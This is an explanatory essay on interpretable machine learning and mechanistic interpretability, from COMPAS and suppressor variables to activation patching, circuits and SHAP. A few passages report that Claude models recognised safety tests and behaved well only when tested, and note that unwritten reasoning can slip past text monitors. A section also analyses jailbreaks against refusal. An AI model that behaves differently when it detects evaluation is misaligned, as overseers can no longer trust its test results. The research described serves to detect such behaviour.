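Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that for high-stakes decisions, people should build models they can read instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or its owner keeps it secret. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit further crimes. It is a black box only because it is secret, since experts designed it by hand and she thinks it would be readable if the company published it.

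Rudin rejects the common assumption that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that consist of meaningful features such as age and income. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, an American military research agency, because it shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain but isn't based on any data. In her own project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more. Entrants in a 2018 credit-scoring competition were asked to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models were just as accurate.

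COMPAS itself seems to have a readable rival. It takes more than 130 factors into account. On records from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about equally accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

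(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS can rule out most lists without trying them, and it found the best one in under a minute.

Rudin's second argument is about faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation of a model and what the model computes. The usual approach is to fit a simple model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, we could use it instead of the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about a tenth of the cases, and we don't know which. Even close agreement doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because the imitation may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found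 that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations.

Rudin also expects readable models to cause fewer mistakes in use. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers on a form with 130 questions, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A judge who can read a model can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

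Rudin gives a reason to expect that a good readable model exists. With a limited amount of data, many different models usually predict about equally well, and if this set of models is large and varied enough, it probably includes some simple ones. The argument doesn't assume that nature is simple. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well, or at least requiring sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

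This case is strong for data in tables but weaker for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's answer is a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the weighted similarities. It is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it is built from, and the comparisons determine its output. But ordinary network layers still compute the similarities, so we can see that the network rates two heads as similar, but not why. Lipton warns that insisting on transparency may sometimes mean giving up better predictions, for example in medicine. Rudin's rule avoids this because it bans a black box only when a readable model does equally well.

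Being readable doesn't make a model an explanation of the world, and Rudin doesn't claim that it does. She notes that in this field "explanation" refers to how a model works, not how the world works. The builders of a readable model can include causal knowledge, but they have to get it from another source.

### A feature with a large weight and no information

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a model with only two features that is completely readable, always right and still easy to misunderstand. Y is the target, and X₂ is a feature that is independent of it, which means that knowing X₂ alone doesn't help us predict Y at all. The other feature is a measurement of Y that X₂ distorts:

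X₁ = Y − X₂.

Rearranging gives Y = X₁ + X₂. The best model therefore adds the two features, each with a weight of 1. Here are some invented values, with all four cases equally common:

| Case | Y | X₂ | X₁ = Y − X₂ | Output = X₁ + X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 14 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| D | 14 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Whether X₂ is 2 or 6, Y is equally likely to be 10 or 14. X₁ is more useful, but when it is 8, Y could still be either. With X₁ alone, the best prediction for cases A and D is 12, which is wrong by 2. Adding X₂ removes the distortion and makes every prediction exact. X₂ is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

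Suppose someone changes the entry for X₂ in case A from 2 to 6 and leaves X₁ at 8. The output rises from 10 to 8 + 6 = 14. Now suppose that X₂ itself changes from 2 to 6 in the world. X₁ falls from 8 to 4, because X₂ distorts it, so the output stays at 4 + 6 = 10. Y also stays at 10. Editing the input therefore has a large effect on the output, even though the real change that the edit seems to represent affects neither the output nor the target.

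We can't change Y by changing X₁ either. In the causal graph, arrows run from Y and X₂ to X₁. If we tampered with the measurement so that X₁ was 12 in case A, the output would be 14, but Y would stay at 10.

Haufe and colleagues give a medical illustration. A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need to adjust for age to tell whether a patient's pressure is unusual. To put invented numbers on this, say that healthy people have a blood pressure of 120 at age 40 and 140 at age 80, and that the disease adds 20 at any age. A reading of 140 could then come from a sick 40-year-old or a healthy 80-year-old. The formula

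blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

gives 20 for everyone with the disease and 0 for everyone without it. A doctor who saw the negative weight might conclude that older people get this disease less often, or even that ageing protects against it. In fact it is equally common at every age.

A suppressor's weight can be positive or negative, and larger or smaller than the weight of the informative feature, as Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, show algebraically. So a large weight is no evidence that a feature matters in the world. Reducing the number of features doesn't solve the problem either, because the best small model may need the suppressor. (Many feature attribution methods also give suppressors credit.)

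The model's weights correctly describe how its output depends on the entries. The model also seems to use X₂, since its predictions get worse without it, although Haufe and colleagues think such examples cast doubt on the idea of a model "using" a feature. Their better point is that we can't tell from a weight how a feature improves the predictions. If a hiring model has a weight for sex, an employer would want to know whether the model is exploiting a link between sex and job performance or removing an irrelevant difference between men and women from some other feature.

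Covariance measures how much two variables rise and fall together. In the table, X₂ has a covariance of 0 with the output, and X₁ has a covariance of 4. From this we can correctly identify X₂ as uninformative on its own, but we can't tell that Y causes X₁ and not the reverse.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) contrast suppressors with confounders, which, unlike suppressors, influence the target. A readable model can give weight to either, and the reader needs to know the causal graph to tell them apart.

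### Different models that predict equally well

Suppose every smoker in a town carries a lighter and nobody else does. One analyst predicts lung cancer with the rule "smokers have a higher risk", and another uses the rule "people who carry lighters have a higher risk". The two models give the same output for every resident, so data from this town cannot show that one is more accurate. Someone who read only the second model might try to prevent cancer by taking away people's lighters, which would not work if they kept smoking.

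Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but they often overlap enough for very different models to be almost equally accurate. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose studying all the good models together. They choose a class of models and a reference model, and collect every model f in the class whose expected loss (its average error on new cases) is at most a small amount ε worse:

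loss(f) ≤ loss(reference) + ε.

For each of these models they measure reliance on a feature by scrambling the feature across people:

reliance = loss with the feature scrambled / loss with the feature intact.

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference to the error, and a reliance of 2 means that scrambling doubles it. The lowest and highest reliance among the good models show how far analysts with equally good models could disagree.

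They applied this to COMPAS. Since they couldn't inspect it, they studied models that predict a defendant's COMPAS score for violent crime, using public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County. They tested reliance on two groups of features:

| Features | Reliance of the reference model | Range among good models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

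Some good models ignored race and sex, and scrambling these two features raised the error of the good models by at most 56%. All the good models depended considerably on age, prior offences and the type of charge. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the COMPAS score. Their conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class depends on these features, or on unrecorded stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does. It is also a conclusion about an algorithm, because the models in this study predicted the COMPAS score, not crime.

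Under extra assumptions, reliance can tell us something about causes in the world. Fisher and colleagues consider a medical treatment and a model that gives the true average outcome for every combination of features. They assume that among patients with the same recorded features, treatment is unrelated to how the patients would do with or without it, and that every such group includes both treated and untreated patients. The model's reliance on the treatment then depends on the treatment's real effects. In the simplest case, half the patients get the treatment, it changes everyone's outcome by the same amount d, and the outcomes vary around their averages with variance v. Their formula becomes

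reliance = 1 + d² / 2v.

If v = 1, the reliance is 3 whether the treatment improves the outcome by 2 points or worsens it by 2 points, so you can't tell from the number alone whether the treatment helps or harms. The assumptions are also hard to satisfy. The invented hospital in the first section violates the second assumption, because all of its patients with asthma got intensive care.

Even if all good models agreed, we couldn't conclude that the features they depend on are causes. In the suppressor example, the only perfectly accurate linear model gives X₂ a weight of 1. Rudin expects readable models to exist because so many models are about equally good, which is known as the Rashomon effect. But the more good models there are, the less we learn about the world from reading one of them.

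### A clear aim and an unequal world

Sometimes a model's builders choose a target that people mistake for something else. American health systems use commercial scores to select patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such score, which affected millions of patients. They compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with separate records of the patients' health, including chronic conditions and signs of uncontrolled illness.

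Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The hospital automatically considered patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and near that cutoff Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

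Race wasn't an input to the algorithm. The gap arose because the algorithm predicted patients' costs, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Even perfectly accurate cost predictions would therefore have given Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

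The aim of predicting costs was clear. If the hospital had used a simple points system to predict them, its staff could have checked every sum and would have found no mistake. They would have discovered the gap only by comparing the scores with patients' health, and explained it only by finding out why the hospital spent less on some patients. Creel makes a similar point about risk scores for criminal defendants. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, people can learn this only by finding out how the data were produced, because the algorithm and the code do not show it.

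### What readers can do with a transparent model

*Seeing without knowing* lists ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and questions the assumption that seeing inside a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Still, a readable model makes several useful things much easier.

People can find errors in a transparent model. The physicians in the pneumonia project could object to the asthma rule because they could see it. A judge with a printed scoring sheet would notice that it gives no points for the seriousness of the crime. Readers need some knowledge of medicine or law to recognize that the asthma rule or the missing item is wrong.

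The person a decision affects can also contest it. Lipton suggests that an explanation helps with this only if its claims could turn out to be false and the decision can be changed when they do. The arrest score meets the first condition. Suppose the 22-year-old's file lists two prior arrests, one of which belongs to somebody with the same name. Correcting the file lowers the score from 2 to 1 and the estimated risk from 73.1% to 50%, and the defendant's lawyer can work this out in court. The lawyer would need evidence from outside the model to argue that arrests are a poor measure of crime in the defendant's neighbourhood.

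A readable model can also prompt a good causal question. A doctor who notices the weight of −0.5 for age in the blood pressure formula can ask whether older people get the disease less often or whether the formula is correcting for something. Counting cases at different ages would answer the first question, and measuring healthy people's blood pressure at different ages would help answer the second.

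## Causal claims about the inside of a neural network

Nobody can check a large neural network the way a lawyer can check a points system, by reading it, even though its developers have every number in it. Mechanistic interpretability is research into the internal parts and steps a neural network uses to compute its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a strange science. Its researchers can observe every part of a network exactly, repeat any experiment and change any number, yet they usually can't say how the network solves a problem.

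Much of this work concerns language models, networks that take in a text (the prompt) and output a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. After training, the weights are the same for every prompt. Most experiments study the activations, the numbers the units pass on, which differ from prompt to prompt.

### Changing one part and measuring the output

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris". Suppose we suspect that a small group of units in the fifth layer encodes which landmark the prompt mentions. We run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and save the activations. Then we run the Eiffel Tower prompt, but replace the suspected units' activations with the saved ones and let the later layers compute as usual. If the probability of "Rome" rises from 1% to 60%, these units have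 a causal effect on the answer. In do notation, with h for their activations, we have compared P(Rome | do(h = Colosseum values)) with the ordinary P(Rome). Replacing the whole layer's activations would show very little, because the later layers get all their input from that layer and would finish computing the answer for the Colosseum.

Researchers call this activation patching. They can also remove a component by setting its activations to zero or to their average (ablation), or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering). The choice of method can affect the result. If a unit's activation is never near zero on ordinary text, setting it to zero may disrupt the network whatever the unit normally does. Joshi and colleagues warn that a measured effect may come partly from how the experimenters made the change.

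A component that is active at the right moment may have no effect on the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results from the company that develops the Claude language models, illustrates this with a simple example. Researchers in this field call a pattern of activations inside a network a "feature". Input variables such as age are also called features, so "internal feature" is a less ambiguous term for the patterns.

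When the model was asked for the colour of grass, two internal features, A and B, were active, and the usual descriptions linked both to green. Inhibiting feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting feature A did not change it. Feature A was connected to later features for the colour codes that programmers use. When the model was asked for the code for green, inhibiting feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

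Anthropic's researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking internal features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and they asked a language model to rank the candidates. A score of 0 would mean it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Adding the words each feature promoted and the later features it connected to improved the score to 0.355. At least in these deliberately difficult groups, knowing only when a feature was active was little better than guessing at what it did.

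### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. Joshi and colleagues describe one that uses the activations of layer 12 to predict whether a text is positive or negative, and it is right 92% of the time. It is a logistic regression, like one of the pneumonia models, but its inputs are activations instead of findings about a patient. The evidence is correlational, because nobody changes anything inside the network. It shows that the information is available in layer 12, but the later layers may not use it.

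Probes of BERT, an older language model, could tell nouns from verbs and other parts of speech with over 97% accuracy. But Joshi and colleagues recount that similar probes also did well on randomly assigned labels, which suggests that some had memorised their examples. When other researchers removed the information the probes relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

A probe can only look for a property that someone has thought of. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find internal features without such a list. Single units are often hard to interpret: Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, mentions a famous one in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few internal features from a large collection. Its training minimises

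(error in reconstructing the activations) + λ × (total size of the feature values).

The second term favours descriptions in which most values are zero, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers then name a feature by looking at texts that activate it, often with the help of a language model. This evidence is correlational too, until someone inhibits or steers the feature and measures the output.

Several sets of features can fit equally well. Suppose two numbers in a network record how loud the speech and the music are in a sound clip. An autoencoder could use speech and music as its features, or their sum and difference, because we can work out either pair from the other. Speech and music give more zeros if each clip contains only one of them, while the sum and difference give more zeros if the two are always equally loud, because the difference is then always zero. The features therefore depend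 on the clips as well as on the network. Joshi and colleagues also cite work in which automatic descriptions of features got high scores even when the underlying structure was random.

### Circuits and causal abstraction

A circuit is a set of units and connections in a network that leads from the input to the output and produces some behaviour. The evidence for circuits comes mostly from interventions. Researchers can remove everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour continues, or remove the circuit and see whether the behaviour stops.

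These two tests can give conflicting results. Imagine a network with two routes to the same answer, each enough by itself. The behaviour survives if we keep only the first route, so we might call that route the mechanism. But the behaviour also survives if we remove only that route, which might lead us to call it irrelevant. The first route is sufficient but not necessary. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing for both sufficiency and necessity, and think that many descriptions of "the" circuit for a behaviour go beyond the evidence.

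Causal abstraction starts from a guess about the network's algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we guess that it first adds x and y, then adds z to that subtotal. We also guess which units hold the subtotal. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the subtotal is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4, 4 and 1, the subtotal is 8 and the answer is 9. If we copy the second subtotal into the first calculation, our algorithm gives 8 + 3 = 11. We then copy the activations of the chosen units from the second run into the first and check whether the network also outputs 11.

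Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. This interventional evidence is more demanding than comparing answers, because two algorithms can give the same answers to ordinary inputs but different ones after a swap.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

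A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself, not the larger software system around it, which may choose words at random, search the web or combine several models. An explanation of a chatbot's behaviour in terms of its search tool could be correct and causal without being model-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this restriction is partly a historical accident.

An explanation is "ontic" if it refers to things that really exist, such as activations. This condition excludes idealisations that help people predict a network's behaviour but don't correspond to anything in the network. Sparse autoencoders have difficulty meeting it because their features come from a second network and might be only a convenient summary.

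A causal-mechanistic explanation follows every step of the process from cause to effect. Showing that X changes the probability of Y is not enough, so a probe doesn't qualify by itself. This requirement also excludes explanations that cite only a general law or only a purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood.

An explanation is falsifiable if evidence could show it to be wrong. Someone might claim that an internal feature makes a model honest, and blame every failed test on another feature that nobody has found yet. No experiment could count against that claim, so it wouldn't be falsifiable.

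Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the activations at each layer. An explanation that reaches the same outputs by different steps is faithful only in the first sense.

### A refusal at three levels

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show what researchers can conclude at each of Pearl's three levels.

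| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | We can read off refusal from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks. |
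| Counterfactual | This jailbreak worked. Which change in the activations would have made the model refuse? | This change would have led to a refusal in this run. | The same change would work for other prompts. |

At the first level, researchers might collect prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and find that h, the activations of some layer, predicts whether the model refuses. This could be because h causes refusal. But an earlier layer might respond to violent words and affect both h and the refusal by separate routes. That earlier layer would then be a confounder, and changing h would not affect whether the model refuses.

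To rule this out, they replace h with a fixed value and count refusals again. If the model refused 5% of the test prompts before and refuses 80% now, changing h can control refusal, but the model may not normally produce refusals this way. The new value might also affect something else, such as how suspicious the model's answers are in general, and a new jailbreak might work through a different mechanism.

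Joshi and colleagues think the third level is the hardest, because a counterfactual requires a model of the background conditions that have to stay fixed. This seems less of an obstacle for one run of a network than for Mary and her aspirin. The prompt and the weights determine every activation, so we can run the same prompt again and change only h. If the software picks words at random, we can reuse the random numbers. It is harder to say whether the model would have refused if it had classified the request as dangerous. To answer that, we need to know which activations make up this classification and what else would have changed with it. One open question Joshi and colleagues list is when patching gives the right answer to a counterfactual.

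Joshi and colleagues also had language models label 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. For 53.5% of the claims with a usable score, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supported. This figure depends heavily on how one reads certain verbs. The labelling guide put "encodes" on the third level, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can find the information. The models also agreed only moderately about the wording. Joshi and colleagues say the result is about the field's vocabulary and should not count as evidence that its findings are unreliable.

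### One network, thousands of explanations

Even careful interventions may not lead to a single explanation. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions leave only one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to try every possible circuit.

Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to calculate it. One is to check that A or B is 1 but not both. Another is to check that A is 1 without B, or B is 1 without A.

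| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first method uses the third and fourth columns, and the second uses the fifth and sixth. Both give the same answers, so only the intermediate steps can show which method a network uses.

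The network had two inputs, two layers of three units each, and one output. Méloux and colleagues first searched it for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to read every unit in each circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with the unit's activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

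They then went in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for units that could carry out the steps. They found 159 placements with a perfect IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm. Swapping intermediate values is meant to identify the algorithm, but here it couldn't distinguish between the two.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the number of units per layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations went from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These are undercounts, because the circuit search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease was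 no longer significant beyond four operations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. Each of these, attached to the unaltered earlier layers, gives a different circuit for the whole network.

It is unclear how much this problem matters for language models, which are far larger and have to do many things at once. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the difference but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should show why. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since several may be equally simple, and one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject an otherwise good explanation.

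All 85 circuits can also be sufficient for XOR without contradicting one another. They conflict only when someone calls one of them the mechanism. The network's weights are known and determine every output exactly, but the experiments don't establish which simpler account of those weights is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a unique ideal explanation. If they are right, researchers need stricter tests to find it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for leaving a part out.

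### From the network to the disease

A successful mechanistic explanation would be a causal explanation of the model. It would trace how an input leads to an output and predict what happens when someone changes a step in between. If the network does medical work, people may hope the explanation also explains the disease.

Suppose a network estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and an internal feature F is high for most patients who have the disease. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three criteria, taken from Jacqueline Harding, to decide whether activations represent something. F has to carry information about pneumonia, the network has to use this information, and it must be possible for F to be wrong. F meets the first criterion because a probe can predict pneumonia from it, and the second because the network's estimates get worse when researchers remove F. It meets the third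 because researchers can copy a high value of F from the run for a sick patient into the run for a healthy one, which raises the healthy patient's estimate from 5% to 80%.

Changing F does not affect the healthy patient's lungs, because it alters only what comes after F in the causal chain. An infection inflames the lungs, the inflammation produces a pale patch on the X-ray, and the patch affects the estimate through F. If researchers worked backwards from F and explained every step, they would reach the X-ray's pixels. These inputs show the effects of pneumonia but do not include the bacteria that caused it.

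Like the network in Rudin's example, F might respond to the word "portable" rather than to the patch. It could still meet all three criteria if portable machines are common enough among patients with pneumonia. Further experiments on the network, such as erasing the word from the images, could reveal this, which would be a valuable discovery about the model.

Adding possible causes to the inputs would not be enough. In the town where every smoker carries a lighter and nobody else does, a network could predict lung cancer from an internal feature that depends only on lighters. Interventions on the network would correctly show that lighters raise the predicted risk. To find out whether lighters cause cancer, someone would have to study people who smoke without lighters or carry lighters without smoking. An internal feature can suggest a hypothesis for such a study, but the evidence has to come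 from outside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a similar distinction, saying that they want to explain networks themselves and that fields such as medical diagnosis are of secondary interest.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Some leading research groups no longer aim mainly for a complete account of a network. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering networks to solving specific safety problems. They thought near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach but didn't rule it out.

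Their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, was one reason. They had measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct the activations, but in hindsight they found it hard to say what a better score meant. They had also predicted that probes built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this prediction mostly turned out to be wrong. They now recommend choosing a proxy task, meaning a measurable task on which success would be real evidence of progress towards the final goal.

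They give an example from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it did. Researchers subtracted a pattern of activations associated with this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a complete account of the model to do this. But 8% is a good estimate of the model's behaviour outside tests only if the subtraction changed little else, and Joshi and colleagues point out that steering of this kind often affects several things at once.

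Joshi and colleagues think that the pragmatic approach can't avoid questions about mechanisms for long. Success on a proxy task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations of the model that would hold on the proxy but fail elsewhere. They see the probes' failure on unfamiliar data as an example. One reader of the DeepMind post objected more broadly that scientists who choose problems by their expected impact may miss the most important discoveries, which are hard to plan.

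Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. It now concentrates on work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss something. Another is that the company needs to investigate real cases of unwanted behaviour.

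According to Lindsey, the unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Some of these tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised some tests as tests without saying so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation, but, as with a probe, it doesn't show which information the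 model uses.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic than some about understanding networks, and thinks researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated things into the same units. In the image network that provided much of this evidence, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most units even in very large models, and can study them directly without a sparse autoencoder.

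testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous reply, welcomes Goodfire's work but asks which texts it used. Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of certain units' activations increased a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. An average like this could hide large failures on rare inputs, and safety researchers care most about unusual situations. The reply proposes repeating the experiments with jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

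## Feature attribution after training

Finding a mechanism inside a network takes a lot of work and access to its activations. Many people who want an explanation only want to know how much each part of the input mattered. A feature attribution method assigns each feature a number, such as +0.20 for a patient's age and −0.05 for blood pressure. ("Feature" again means an input variable, not a pattern inside a network.) Analysts apply these methods after training, and several methods require only sending inputs to the model and reading the outputs. Analysts can therefore use the same method on a neural network, a points system or a secret commercial score.

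### LIME, gradients and Shapley values

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that imitates a model with a much simpler one in the neighbourhood of a single input. One of their examples is a program that sorts newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain one result, LIME makes many copies of the message with random words deleted, runs the program on each copy, and fits a weighted sum of the words to the outputs. It looks for the simple model g that minimises

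Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

Here f(z) is the program's output for copy z, π(z) is larger for copies that are more similar to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in this case by limiting the number of words. The weights in g are the attributions. If deleting a word lowers the probability of "atheism" from 0.9 to 0.6, whichever other words are missing, that word gets a weight of 0.3.

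The program classified 94% of the test messages correctly, but the words that LIME highlighted included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Anyone who sees this will expect the program to do badly on texts from elsewhere. LIME can also miss things. For example, greying out patches of a photograph won't reveal that a model labels every sepia-toned picture "retro".

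A gradient is the slope of the output as one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. For images, it gives a heatmap of the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. The gradient can be misleading if the output has levelled off. For example, if a model's output is x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, although reducing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

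Integrated Gradients deals with this by comparing the input x with a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, and averaging the slope along the straight line between them:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope for feature i on the way from x′ to x).

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so it averages ½. The attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the difference between the outputs at 2 and at 0. A method is called complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

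Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way for players to divide what they have earned together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the output as their earnings. They call their version SHAP. Let v(S) be the output we would expect if we knew only the features in the set S. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

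φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula is less complicated than it looks. Reveal the features one at a time, note how much v changes when feature i appears, and take the average over every possible order.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties they consider desirable. The values add up to the difference between this output and the average output. A feature that is missing from the input gets a value of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, its value doesn't go down.

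### Leaving a feature out

The formula doesn't determine v(S). A model with ten inputs needs ten numbers, so if we treat only three as known, we have to choose how to fill in the other seven.

One option is to fill them in from people who share the known values. If we know that someone is 80, we use the blood pressures of other 80-year-olds. This is the observational choice:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

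The other option is to fill them in from everybody, whatever the known values are, so that an 80-year-old may get the blood pressure of a 20-year-old. This is the interventional choice:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

The observational and interventional methods give the same values if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP observationally but mostly calculated it interventionally, which is easier, and treated the result as an approximation of the observational values.

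Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the supposed approximation is the right definition. They distinguish a person's real age from the age someone types into the computer. The typed entries cause the output. Typing in a different age doesn't change the other entries, so we should draw them from their usual distribution without adjusting them to the new age. The interventional v(S) is then the expected output under do(X_S = x_S), as long as the do refers to the typed entries.

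They use an example with two features, A and B, to illustrate the problem with the observational choice. The features are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. The model outputs A and ignores B. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The observational choice gives each feature 0.25, even though changing B never affects the output. The interventional choice gives A the whole 0.5.

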